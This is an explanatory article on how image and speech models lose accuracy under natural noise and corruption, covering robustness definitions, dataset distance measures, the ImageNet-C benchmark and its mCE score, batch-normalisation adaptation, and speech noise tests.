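# Non-adversarial robustness: how deep networks lose accuracy under noise and away from their training data

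## What non-adversarial robustness means

Non-adversarial robustness is how well a trained model keeps its accuracy when its inputs are noisy, blurred or unfamiliar, but not deliberately chosen to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly in deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the millions of adjustable numbers in those layers.

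An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, is a network that assigns each photograph it receives one of a thousand labels. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that the training photographs came from, in which a dog is much more likely to appear in daylight than in a hailstorm. Developers test the classifier on photographs from the same source that they kept out of training. The share it labels wrongly is the *test error*, also called clean error when the test photographs are unaltered. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports a clean error of 23.9% for ResNet-50, a standard network in this literature.

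A photograph of a dog taken at dusk comes out grainy because too little light reaches the sensor. A person can still recognise the dog, so the correct label has not changed. Researchers call this a *corruption*, meaning a change that degrades the input without changing its correct label. The figure of 23.9% is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle this photograph, because the test set contained hardly any grainy images. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) report in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that accuracy often falls by as much as 30 to 40% from clean to naturally degraded images.

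A network's layers turn an image's pixels into successive lists of numbers, called features. In ResNet-50, the last list before the decision has 2,048 entries. If we treat these entries as coordinates, every photograph becomes a point in a *feature space*. Training arranges this space so that photographs of dogs mostly land near each other, and the final layer divides it into regions, one per label. Adding grain to a photograph of a dog moves its point. The label stays the same if the point remains inside the dog region, but the classifier makes an error if the point crosses a border. A feature can therefore change a lot without changing the label. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) counts a feature as robust to a corruption when the normalised difference between its clean and corrupted values stays below a threshold $\gamma$, whether or not the prediction changes.

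### The average case and the worst case

Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found few formal definitions of robustness. They single out a definition by Hendrycks and Dietterich as the most relevant. Hendrycks and Dietterich present it alongside the usual definition of robustness to attack.

Write $f$ for the classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that supplies photographs $x$ with correct labels $y$. Ordinary accuracy is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$, the probability that $f$ labels a random photograph correctly. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions, each of them a function $c$ that takes a clean photograph and returns a degraded one, and give each a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. *Corruption robustness* is

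$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big].$$

In words: draw a corruption at random, common ones more often than rare ones, apply it to a random photograph, and ask how often the classifier is right. *Adversarial robustness* replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The probability is again over random photographs from $\mathcal{D}$, $\delta$ is a change added to the pixels, and $b$ is a small budget. The size of the change is $\|\delta\|_p$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value when $p=\infty$ and ordinary straight-line length when $p=2$. The attacker picks the most damaging change that the budget allows.

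Read literally, this formula has one $\delta$ for all photographs. Attackers normally tailor a new one to each photograph, which moves the minimum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Under this stricter reading, a photograph counts as correct only if no change within the budget produces a wrong label.

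Suppose someone makes 1,000 copies of the dog photograph, each with different random grain, and the classifier labels 990 of them correctly. Its average score on this photograph is 99%. But if any of the ten mislabeled copies lies within the budget, an attacker can submit that copy every time, so the worst-case score is 0. The attacker may not need much skill. If each try has a 1% chance of causing an error, random guessing finds one within 100 tries about 63% of the time ($1-0.99^{100}$), and within 300 tries about 95% of the time.

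Worst-case accuracy is guaranteed to be a lower bound on average-case accuracy only if every corruption fits inside the budget, and many don't. A defence against attacks therefore may not protect against noise. Random noise alters every pixel a little, and the total change can be far larger than what attack researchers consider small. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels fully black or white, so for $p=\infty$ it is about as large as a change can be, and Drenkow and colleagues cite it as a corruption that trivially violates such bounds. Geometry still links average-case and worst-case accuracy, because when errors are frequent under noise, they cannot all lie far from the clean image.

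Corrupted and adversarial inputs differ in kind as well as in size. *Larger is not Better*, a survey of corruption robustness by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), points out that fog does not depend on the model, whereas an attacker uses knowledge of a specific model to build adversarial noise. *Suppress and Diversify* adds that adversarial changes are typically fine, meaningless pixel noise, while fog and blur have a global structure that appears as a shift in what the features represent.

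A measure of robustness can also fall between these two. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) proposed training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them, because training against the worst case can be overly conservative and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The classifier is wrong on 1% of the dog photograph's noisy copies, so the photograph would pass with an error tolerance of 2% and fail with a tolerance of 0.5%.

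Safety engineers have reason to want another compromise, which averages performance within each condition and takes the worst case across conditions. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) works through part of a safety case for a driverless regional train, whose camera system has to find the track. It leaves out attacks on the grounds that the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of a tailored attack as negligible. For natural variation, it requires the track detector to reach a separate threshold under every listed condition, including sensor noise, bad light, dust or droplets on the lens, and bad weather. Each threshold depends on how likely and how severe the condition is. Separate thresholds seem right for a train, because a good score in drizzle should not make up for failure in fog.

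A plain average also has a weakness, because it depends on how the conditions are weighted. The definition requires real-world frequencies, and nobody has good figures for them. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from fifteen corruption types at five strengths, gives every type equal weight. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural conditions vary widely in frequency and consequences. The choice of weights can change a model's score dramatically. Suppose a model is right on 90% of rainy photographs and 40% of snowy ones. Equal weights give it 65%, but it will score 85% in bad weather in a city where rain is nine times as common as snow, and 45% where the ratio is reversed.

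### The tail view and the shift view

Under the formulas, a corrupted photograph such as the grainy dog could be either an unusual draw from the same source as the training photographs or a draw from a different source.

Drenkow and colleagues treat a corruption as an unlikely draw from an unchanged distribution. They model a photograph as the result of a chain of causes: the surroundings (weather, light, other objects in the way), the object of interest, the sensor, and any later processing such as JPEG compression. Each cause has its own probability distribution, and a corruption is a value from the tail of one of them. For the weather and lighting, which they write $E_A$, this means $p(E_A=e_{\text{corrupt}})<\delta$, where $\delta$ is here a small probability.

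Their example is a street-sign classifier for a self-driving car, built for one region. Snow on that region's signs is a tail event. Moving the car to another country is a *distribution shift*, because the signs, the language and the landscape change. Snow could remain a tail event even across several places if it is rare in all of them, as it is in Egypt and Florida.

Most benchmark papers describe the same snow as a shift. Wang and colleagues build this into their definition: common corruptions are visible distortions that shift the data away from the original training distribution. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, class corruptions as "synthetic" distribution shifts and put adversarial examples in the same category. The precise version is in Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness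 against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. With $p_s$ for the distribution of the training data and $p_t$ for that of the test data, there is *covariate shift* when

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)\quad\text{and}\quad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

The mix of photographs changes, and the relation between a photograph and its label does not.

For a tester who holds the tail view, an ordinary test set is nearly useless for measuring robustness. If one photograph in 1,000 shows snow, a classifier that goes from always right to always wrong on snow loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test set of 50,000 photographs would contain about 50 snowy ones, and an accuracy of 50% measured on 50 photographs has a standard error of 7 points. So the tester has to make snow artificially common, for every type of sign, and compare the result with performance in ordinary weather. The tester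 should also establish how rare snow really is and keep it out of training, since it is hard to claim that a model is robust to rare events after training it on thousands of them. Drenkow and colleagues found that 18 of their 53 studies trained on corruptions. In 10 of those, the training corruptions appeared to match the test ones, which they considered probably unfair.

On the shift view, the tester compares accuracy on two datasets without estimating how likely either is. This view also makes it easier to see that corruptions tend to last, which is easy to miss when each corrupted photograph is treated separately. A car's camera records many hail images in a row during a hailstorm, and dirt on a factory camera stays until someone wipes it off. Schneider and colleagues argued that a model should therefore be allowed to adapt to unlabelled corrupted images before it is tested.

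Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. The stored values come from the training photographs and are wrong for foggy ones. Schneider and colleagues recomputed them on the corrupted images, with no labels and no retraining. The mean corruption error of ResNet-50 (its error on ImageNet-C relative to an older baseline network, so lower is better) fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. Adapting to eight images at a time gave 65.0%, and even a single image gave 71.4%. But for the largest network they tried, which other researchers had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, adaptation raised the error slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%.

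Much of the disagreement is about which distributions to compare. Drenkow and colleagues consider the distribution of the real world, which already includes snow. The benchmark papers compare a training set with a test set. A snowy test set is designed to differ from the training set, but it doesn't change the world's distribution. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, call this situation *low-data drift*, in which some value $v$ of an attribute $a$ is rare in training and common in the test: $p_{\text{train}}(a=v)\ll p_{\text{test}}(a=v)$. When the training probability is exactly zero, they call it *unseen data shift*. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that testing on corrupted images is a distribution shift if one assumes a model of the world that gives those images zero probability.

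Each view has a practical weakness. The tail view depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Its threshold $\delta$ has no stated value, and the reviewed studies seldom examined how likely their corruptions were. The shift view does not need these probabilities, but it is so broad that fog, a change of country and an adversarial example all count as shifts. Readers therefore learn little about how hard a test is from the word "shift" unless the size of the shift is also measured.

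### Three distances between datasets

Researchers often measure that size in feature space, because distances between raw pixels are misleading. Shifting a detailed photograph of a dog one pixel to the left changes a large share of the pixel values, even though the dog looks the same. Let $t_1,\dots,t_N$ be the feature lists of the training examples and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ those of the test examples.

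The *nearest-neighbour distance* takes each test example, finds the closest training example, and averages the gaps:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \min_{i}\ d(s_j,t_i),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, use it as a stand-in for how much the two distributions overlap, which is typically impossible to calculate from a finite number of high-dimensional samples. It runs one way only. Regions that the training data cover and the test data ignore add nothing to it, and extra training examples can only make it smaller.

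The *distance between means* averages each dataset into a single point and measures the gap, $\|\bar t-\bar s\|$. This is the simplest form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In general, as *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) sets out, MMD is the distance between means after a further transformation of every point,

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|_k^2,$$

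where $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the transformed means, and the kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two points are, fixes the transformation. The linear kernel leaves the points where they are, which gives back the plain distance between means. The cost of this simplicity is that different distributions can score 0. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the linear kernel as an example of one with this defect and the Gaussian kernel, whose similarity score fades with distance along a bell curve, as one without it.

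The *Fréchet distance* compares spreads as well as means. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces it to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For datasets with means $m_1,m_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$ (tables of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), its square is

$$\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

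where $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ it shrinks to

$$(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

The formula comes from a transport problem, in which the points of one dataset are matched to those of the other so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. Wu explains that the formula gives the exact minimum when both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped). For other shapes, it is in general only a lower bound.

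These distances can disagree widely, even in one dimension. If half the training points are at −5, half are at 5, and every test point is at 0, then both means are 0 and the distance between them is 0. But every test point is 5 away from its nearest training point, so the nearest-neighbour distance is 5. The training points have a standard deviation of 5 and the test points have none, so the squared Fréchet distance is $0^2+(5-0)^2=25$. Comparing only the means would suggest that nothing had shifted, even though no test point is near a training point. Using a Gaussian kernel of width 5 fixes this, giving an MMD of about 0.60 instead of 0.

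Other test sets defeat the other measures. The training points are the same in every row:

| Test points | Distance between means | Nearest-neighbour distance | Squared Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| All at 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Half at 0, a quarter each at −7.07 and 7.07 | 0 | 3.54 | 0 |

When every test point is at 5, the test set is narrower than the training set and contains nothing new, so the nearest-neighbour distance is 0, but the squared Fréchet distance is the largest in the table. A classifier should do well on this test set if it has learned the examples at 5. In the last row, the test set's mean and standard deviation equal those of the training set, so the Fréchet distance is 0, and only the nearest-neighbour distance shows that all the test points are in new places.

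In practice, the distance also depends on which network supplies the features. The best-known application of the Fréchet formula is the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score for computer-generated images that uses features from a specific trained network. According to *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026), this score compares Gaussian approximations of the data after a learned embedding, not the two distributions directly. A different network would place the same photographs at different points, which could reverse the ranking of the same two test sets.

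## ImageNet-C: fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which developers use for testing. This produced 75 altered copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images, all with known labels. Because Hendrycks and Dietterich set the severity of each corruption themselves, researchers don't need to measure how far the test images have shifted.

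The fifteen corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and the blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group has contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and an elastic distortion that stretches or squeezes small patches of the image. Where possible, the programs that generate the corruptions vary them randomly, so the fog differs from one photograph to the next.

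Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to test on these images but discourage training on the same corruptions, and they ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. Earlier work had found that networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs. For tuning, the benchmark includes four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. The rule is not strict, since it allows training on uniform noise, which is quite similar to the Gaussian noise in the test set.

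### The three noises

The formulas and constants here come from YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's released code. The code stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue), scales them to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and corrupts each number separately. In the formulas, $x$ is the clean value and $x'$ is the corrupted one. The function $\text{clip}$ replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

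*Gaussian noise* can appear in photographs taken in low light. The program adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x'=\text{clip}(x+\sigma z),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

*Shot noise*, or Poisson noise, exists because light arrives in separate photons. Even under a perfectly steady lamp, a sensor counts a few more photons in one instant than in the next. The program draws a photon count $k$ from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and converts it back to a brightness:

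$$x'=\text{clip}(k/c),\qquad k\sim\text{Poisson}(cx).$$

The constant $c$ is the average photon count at full brightness, so a smaller $c$ means stronger noise. Before clipping, the standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{x/c}$, so the noise grows with brightness and leaves black areas unchanged.

*Impulse noise* is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and bit errors in the image data can cause it. With probability $p$, the program throws the value away and puts 0 or 1 in its place, with equal chances:

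$$x'=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

| Noise | Constant | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot | $c$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse | $p$ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The top setting, severity 5, is very strong. Gaussian noise turns about 19% of mid-grey values fully black or fully bright. Shot noise leaves only four possible values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). A mid-grey value collects 1.5 photons on average, so it has a 22% chance of collecting none and turning black. Impulse noise replaces 27% of the colour values, so about 61% of pixels have at least one of their three values replaced.

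At severity 5, it is doubtful that the original label still fits the image. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering image features, leaves out this severity because the damage often hides the object. If nobody can see the object, we learn little about the classifier from its error on that image.

The same severity number also stands for different strengths of corruption on different datasets. In CIFAR-10-C, a companion benchmark made from photographs 32 pixels wide, Gaussian noise runs from $\sigma=0.04$ to $\sigma=0.10$, so its strongest setting falls between the two mildest on ImageNet-C.

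### From error rates to one score

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the benchmark's baseline, mislabels 56.5% of the brightened images and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The *corruption error* is

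$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

Because mCE divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, it differs from the share of images the model gets wrong. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but Schneider and colleagues measured its average accuracy on the same images at 39.2%, an error of 60.8%. The division also weights corruptions unequally. One extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error on brightness is smaller.

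The mCE rewards a model for being accurate in general, even if corruption hurts it badly. To isolate the damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error at every severity:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The average over the fifteen types is the *relative mCE*. An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a model and a baseline have these errors, in percent, on one corruption:

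| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Sum of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 23.9 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 325 |
| Baseline | 43.5 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 98 | 418 |

The corruption error is $325/418$, or about 78%. For the relative version, subtract five times the clean error from each sum:

$$\frac{325-5\times 23.9}{418-5\times 43.5}=\frac{205.5}{200.5}\approx 102\%.$$

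The model makes fewer errors than the baseline at every severity. But it loses an average of 41.1 points of accuracy, compared with 40.1 for the baseline, so it does slightly worse on the relative measure.

### Scores in 2019

Real networks followed the same pattern. The table shows some of Hendrycks and Dietterich's published results, in percent. The networks are ordered roughly from older to newer designs, and the last column comes from a companion test, ImageNet-P.

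| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate (ImageNet-P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

Clean error nearly halved between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that the gains came mostly from better overall accuracy.

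The claim that years of progress brought almost no robustness depends on counting the loss in percentage points. AlexNet has only 56.5% accuracy on clean images, so it has less to lose, and under impulse noise it gets almost everything wrong. Its average accuracy under corruption is 21.1%, or 37% of its clean accuracy. ResNet-50 drops from 76.1% to 39.2%, keeping 52%. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. Neither measure is wrong, but the claim is weaker than the relative mCE makes it look.

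Some networks of the time did better even by the relative measure. ResNeXt-50's clean error of 22.9% was close to ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2% and its relative mCE was 88.6%. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% error) but still had a lower mCE, at 73.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried removing noise from the images before classifying them, which raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They attributed the increase to the denoising program blurring away fine detail in images that had other kinds of damage. Denoising might have appeared to help if the benchmark had contained only noise.

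ImageNet-P tests whether a network's answer stays stable when the image changes very slightly. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames that starts from a clean photograph. In one type of sequence, the picture slides to the left one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly rotates, tilts, brightens or changes size. The *flip probability* is the chance that the predicted label changes from one frame to the next. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, with $x^{(i)}_j$ for frame $j$ of sequence $i$, it is

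$$\text{FP}^f=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big).$$

Frames in a noise sequence do not build on each other, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame. The mean flip rate in the table is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over ten types of change.

ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture changed size. Over 30 steps, its label changed between four and five times on average, though a person could easily follow the object. The ranking also differs from ImageNet-C's, since VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower flip rate. Flip probability ignores the correct label, so a classifier that always answers "dog" scores a perfect 0.

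### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the best scores were far lower. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6% for a network of the same name, which learned from a very large collection of images without labels or captions. Its developers then froze the network and trained a simple final layer on ImageNet. In the same comparison, PEcore, which learned from images paired with text, scored 22.7%, and the older DINOv2 scored 24.1%.

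A network would still make errors if corruption did no damage, so its clean error sets a floor for its mCE. DINOv3 mislabels 11.6% of the clean images, which puts its floor at about 15%, and its actual mCE is less than 5 points higher. ResNet-50 has a floor of about 31% and an actual mCE 46 points higher. High clean accuracy alone does not bring a network as close to its floor as DINOv3. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, at 89.1% against 88.4%, but its mCE is 30.0%.

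Small differences between published scores mean little, because test set-ups vary. *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, an archived leaderboard, lists DINOv2 at 28.2%, about 4 points worse than the same network's score in the DINOv3 comparison. The leaderboard's best score is 22%, set in 2021 by a network that adapted to the corrupted images before the test. DINOv3 beat that without adapting, though its developers tested it on images resized to 512 pixels. The benchmark's own leaderboard, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, admits only ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and tested on 224-pixel images. Its best mCE is 53.6%.

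Papers from 2026 are even harder to compare, because mCE now refers to several measures. *ODF-Net* (2026) defines it as 100 minus the average accuracy, without dividing by AlexNet's errors, and warns that its numbers are not comparable with the usual ones. Under that definition, ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C would be 60.8% instead of 76.7%. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) still divides by a reference model's errors, but it uses a different reference model and 49 corruption types.

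The low scores may also be partly due to models having seen these corruptions during training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that training images gathered from the web already contain most of them.

### How noise disturbs the hidden layers

Noise can mislead a network even when the object is still easy to see. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are almost equal, so an early-layer feature that responds to edges stays near zero. Gaussian noise makes neighbouring pixels differ at random, so the feature swings above and below zero all over the sky. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which leaves only the upward swings. If the swings have standard deviation $s$, the feature's average value rises from almost 0 to about $0.4s$, and later layers receive the signal of a faint texture that isn't there.

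Batch normalisation does not correct this, because it uses the mean and standard deviation stored from training. On clean photographs, this gives each feature a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, the range later layers have learned to work with. For example, if the stored mean is 1 and the stored standard deviation is 2, but noise has moved the real ones to 4 and 5, the output has a mean of $(4-1)/2=1.5$ and a standard deviation of $5/2=2.5$. Every later layer then receives values outside its usual range, and the error can build up from layer to layer.

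Schneider and colleagues measured this shift across the layers of ResNet-50 by comparing the stored means and spreads with those of the corrupted images. They used a normalised Wasserstein distance, which under their assumptions is a form of the Fréchet distance. Corruptions that moved the statistics further also caused more errors. The largest shifts were in early and late layers that reduce the image's resolution.

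Recomputing the outdated statistics on the corrupted images raises ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%, which suggests that they cause some of the errors. Corruption lowers the network's accuracy by 36.9 points, and the new statistics recover 11.5 of them, a little under a third. Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifts in means and spreads can mostly explain the loss of performance, but their accuracy figures support a weaker claim. Rescaling a feature returns it to its usual range but can't separate an edge from the noise on top of it.

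A single image already helps if the network keeps part of the old statistics. With $n$ corrupted images, the mean that the network uses is a blend of the stored mean $\mu_s$ and the new one $\mu_t$:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

The variance follows the same rule. The stored value is weighted as if it came from $N$ images, so with $N=16$ and a single corrupted image, the new statistics get a weight of $1/17$, or about 6%. One image can be enough because each feature has a value at every position in the image, which gives thousands of values in the early layers. Without the stored statistics ($N=0$), the adapted network needs about eight images to beat the unadapted one.

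Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found almost the same effect in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. They raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, and they report that a few images, such as 32, are enough. The method also helps networks that have already had special training. Schneider and colleagues lowered the mCE from 53.6% to 45.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images, and from 63.4% to 53.6% for one trained on noise by the method of *A simple way to make neural networks robust*.

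The improvement nearly disappears when the images in a batch have different corruptions. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the types and severities together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Statistics averaged over fog, noise and blur suit none of them well. The method would therefore do little for a website where strangers upload unrelated photographs. It also failed on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 nearly always misclassifies, where the error stayed above 99%. The problem there seems to be the features the network learned.

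Batch normalisation is not the root cause of the accuracy loss on corrupted images. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately and so stores none that can go out of date. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 72.4%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network and 62.2% for the ordinary network with its normalisation statistics recomputed on corrupted images.

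Other kinds of adaptation can improve accuracy much less. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a method for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The method raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 26.3%, but accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 13.0% to 12.9%.

### The JPEG artefact

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, and they acknowledged that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage. This damage can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an Inception v3 network that they had trained on images with Gaussian noise. When they added severity-5 Gaussian noise in memory, without JPEG compression, the network was right 57% of the time. It was right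 10% of the time on the released files for the same corruption, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

The gap also appears when Ford and colleagues average over all five severities. These are accuracies in percent:

| Network | Images | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | In memory | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary Inception v3 | Released files | 36.6 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
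| Trained on noise | In memory | 67.5 | 67.5 | 66.4 |
| Trained on noise | Released files | 40.3 | 38.8 | 37.7 |

When the noisy images are read from JPEG files instead of being tested in memory, the ordinary network loses about 4 points of accuracy and the noise-trained one loses between 27 and 29. Noise training therefore appears to add 27 points of accuracy under Gaussian noise in the in-memory test, but fewer than 4 in the test on files. This is probably because the network trained only on uncompressed noise, and JPEG compression changes the noise pattern by simplifying the finest detail in each small block of the image. Random noise consists largely of such detail.

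Compression can reverse a ranking. In the mildest fog, the noise-trained network is 2.1 points worse than the ordinary one on images corrupted in memory, but 1.6 points better on the compressed files. Compression also makes the contrast corruption harder. At severity 4, the ordinary network's accuracy drops from 30.7% in memory to 16.2% on the files. At that severity, the program reduces the image's contrast to a tenth of the original, and compression probably removes many of the faint differences that remain.

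The benchmark's instructions, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, still strongly recommend using the JPEG files so that everyone tests on identical images. Consistency is a good reason to share files, but it doesn't require lossy compression. Ford and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10-C files store exact pixel values. A better argument for the JPEGs is that phones and cameras usually compress their noisy photographs too, so the files may be closer to everyday images than images with uncompressed noise are. But the Gaussian noise score then measures performance under noise followed by compression, and a network can do badly on it without being especially sensitive to noise.

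## Noise in speech, text and vision-language models

Noise tests for speech, text and vision-language models follow the same plan as ImageNet-C, but each kind of input needs its own measure of noise. A model trained on language can often predict a damaged word from the words around it.

### Speech

Speech researchers state how strong the noise is compared with the voice. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), in decibels (dB), is

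$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $P$ is average power, the mean of the squared sound wave. At 10 dB the noise has a tenth of the speech's power, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times as much. To make a test clip, researchers multiply a noise recording by whatever constant gives the chosen ratio and add it to the speech. ImageNet-C works differently, because it adds Gaussian noise of the same strength to every photograph, so a faint photograph suffers more than a vivid one.

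The usual score is the *word error rate* (WER). If the speaker said $N$ words, and the program replaced $S$ of them, dropped $D$ and added $I$ extra ones, then

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Suppose someone says "turn the lights off in the kitchen" and the program writes "turn lights of in the the kitchen". It has dropped one word, replaced one and added one, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, under noise in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They added white noise (a steady hiss) or the sound of a busy pub to LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. Many rival programs trained mainly on LibriSpeech beat Whisper when the noise was very faint (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB), but all of them did worse than Whisper in pub noise when the ratio was below 10 dB.

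Newer models tolerate a lot of noise on the same recordings. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports these word error rates, in percent, for two NVIDIA models with added music and noise:

| Model | 100 dB | 25 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 1.92 | 1.96 | 2.15 | 2.62 | 4.82 | 12.21 |
| Canary | 2.18 | 2.01 | 2.29 | 2.80 | 5.08 | 19.38 |

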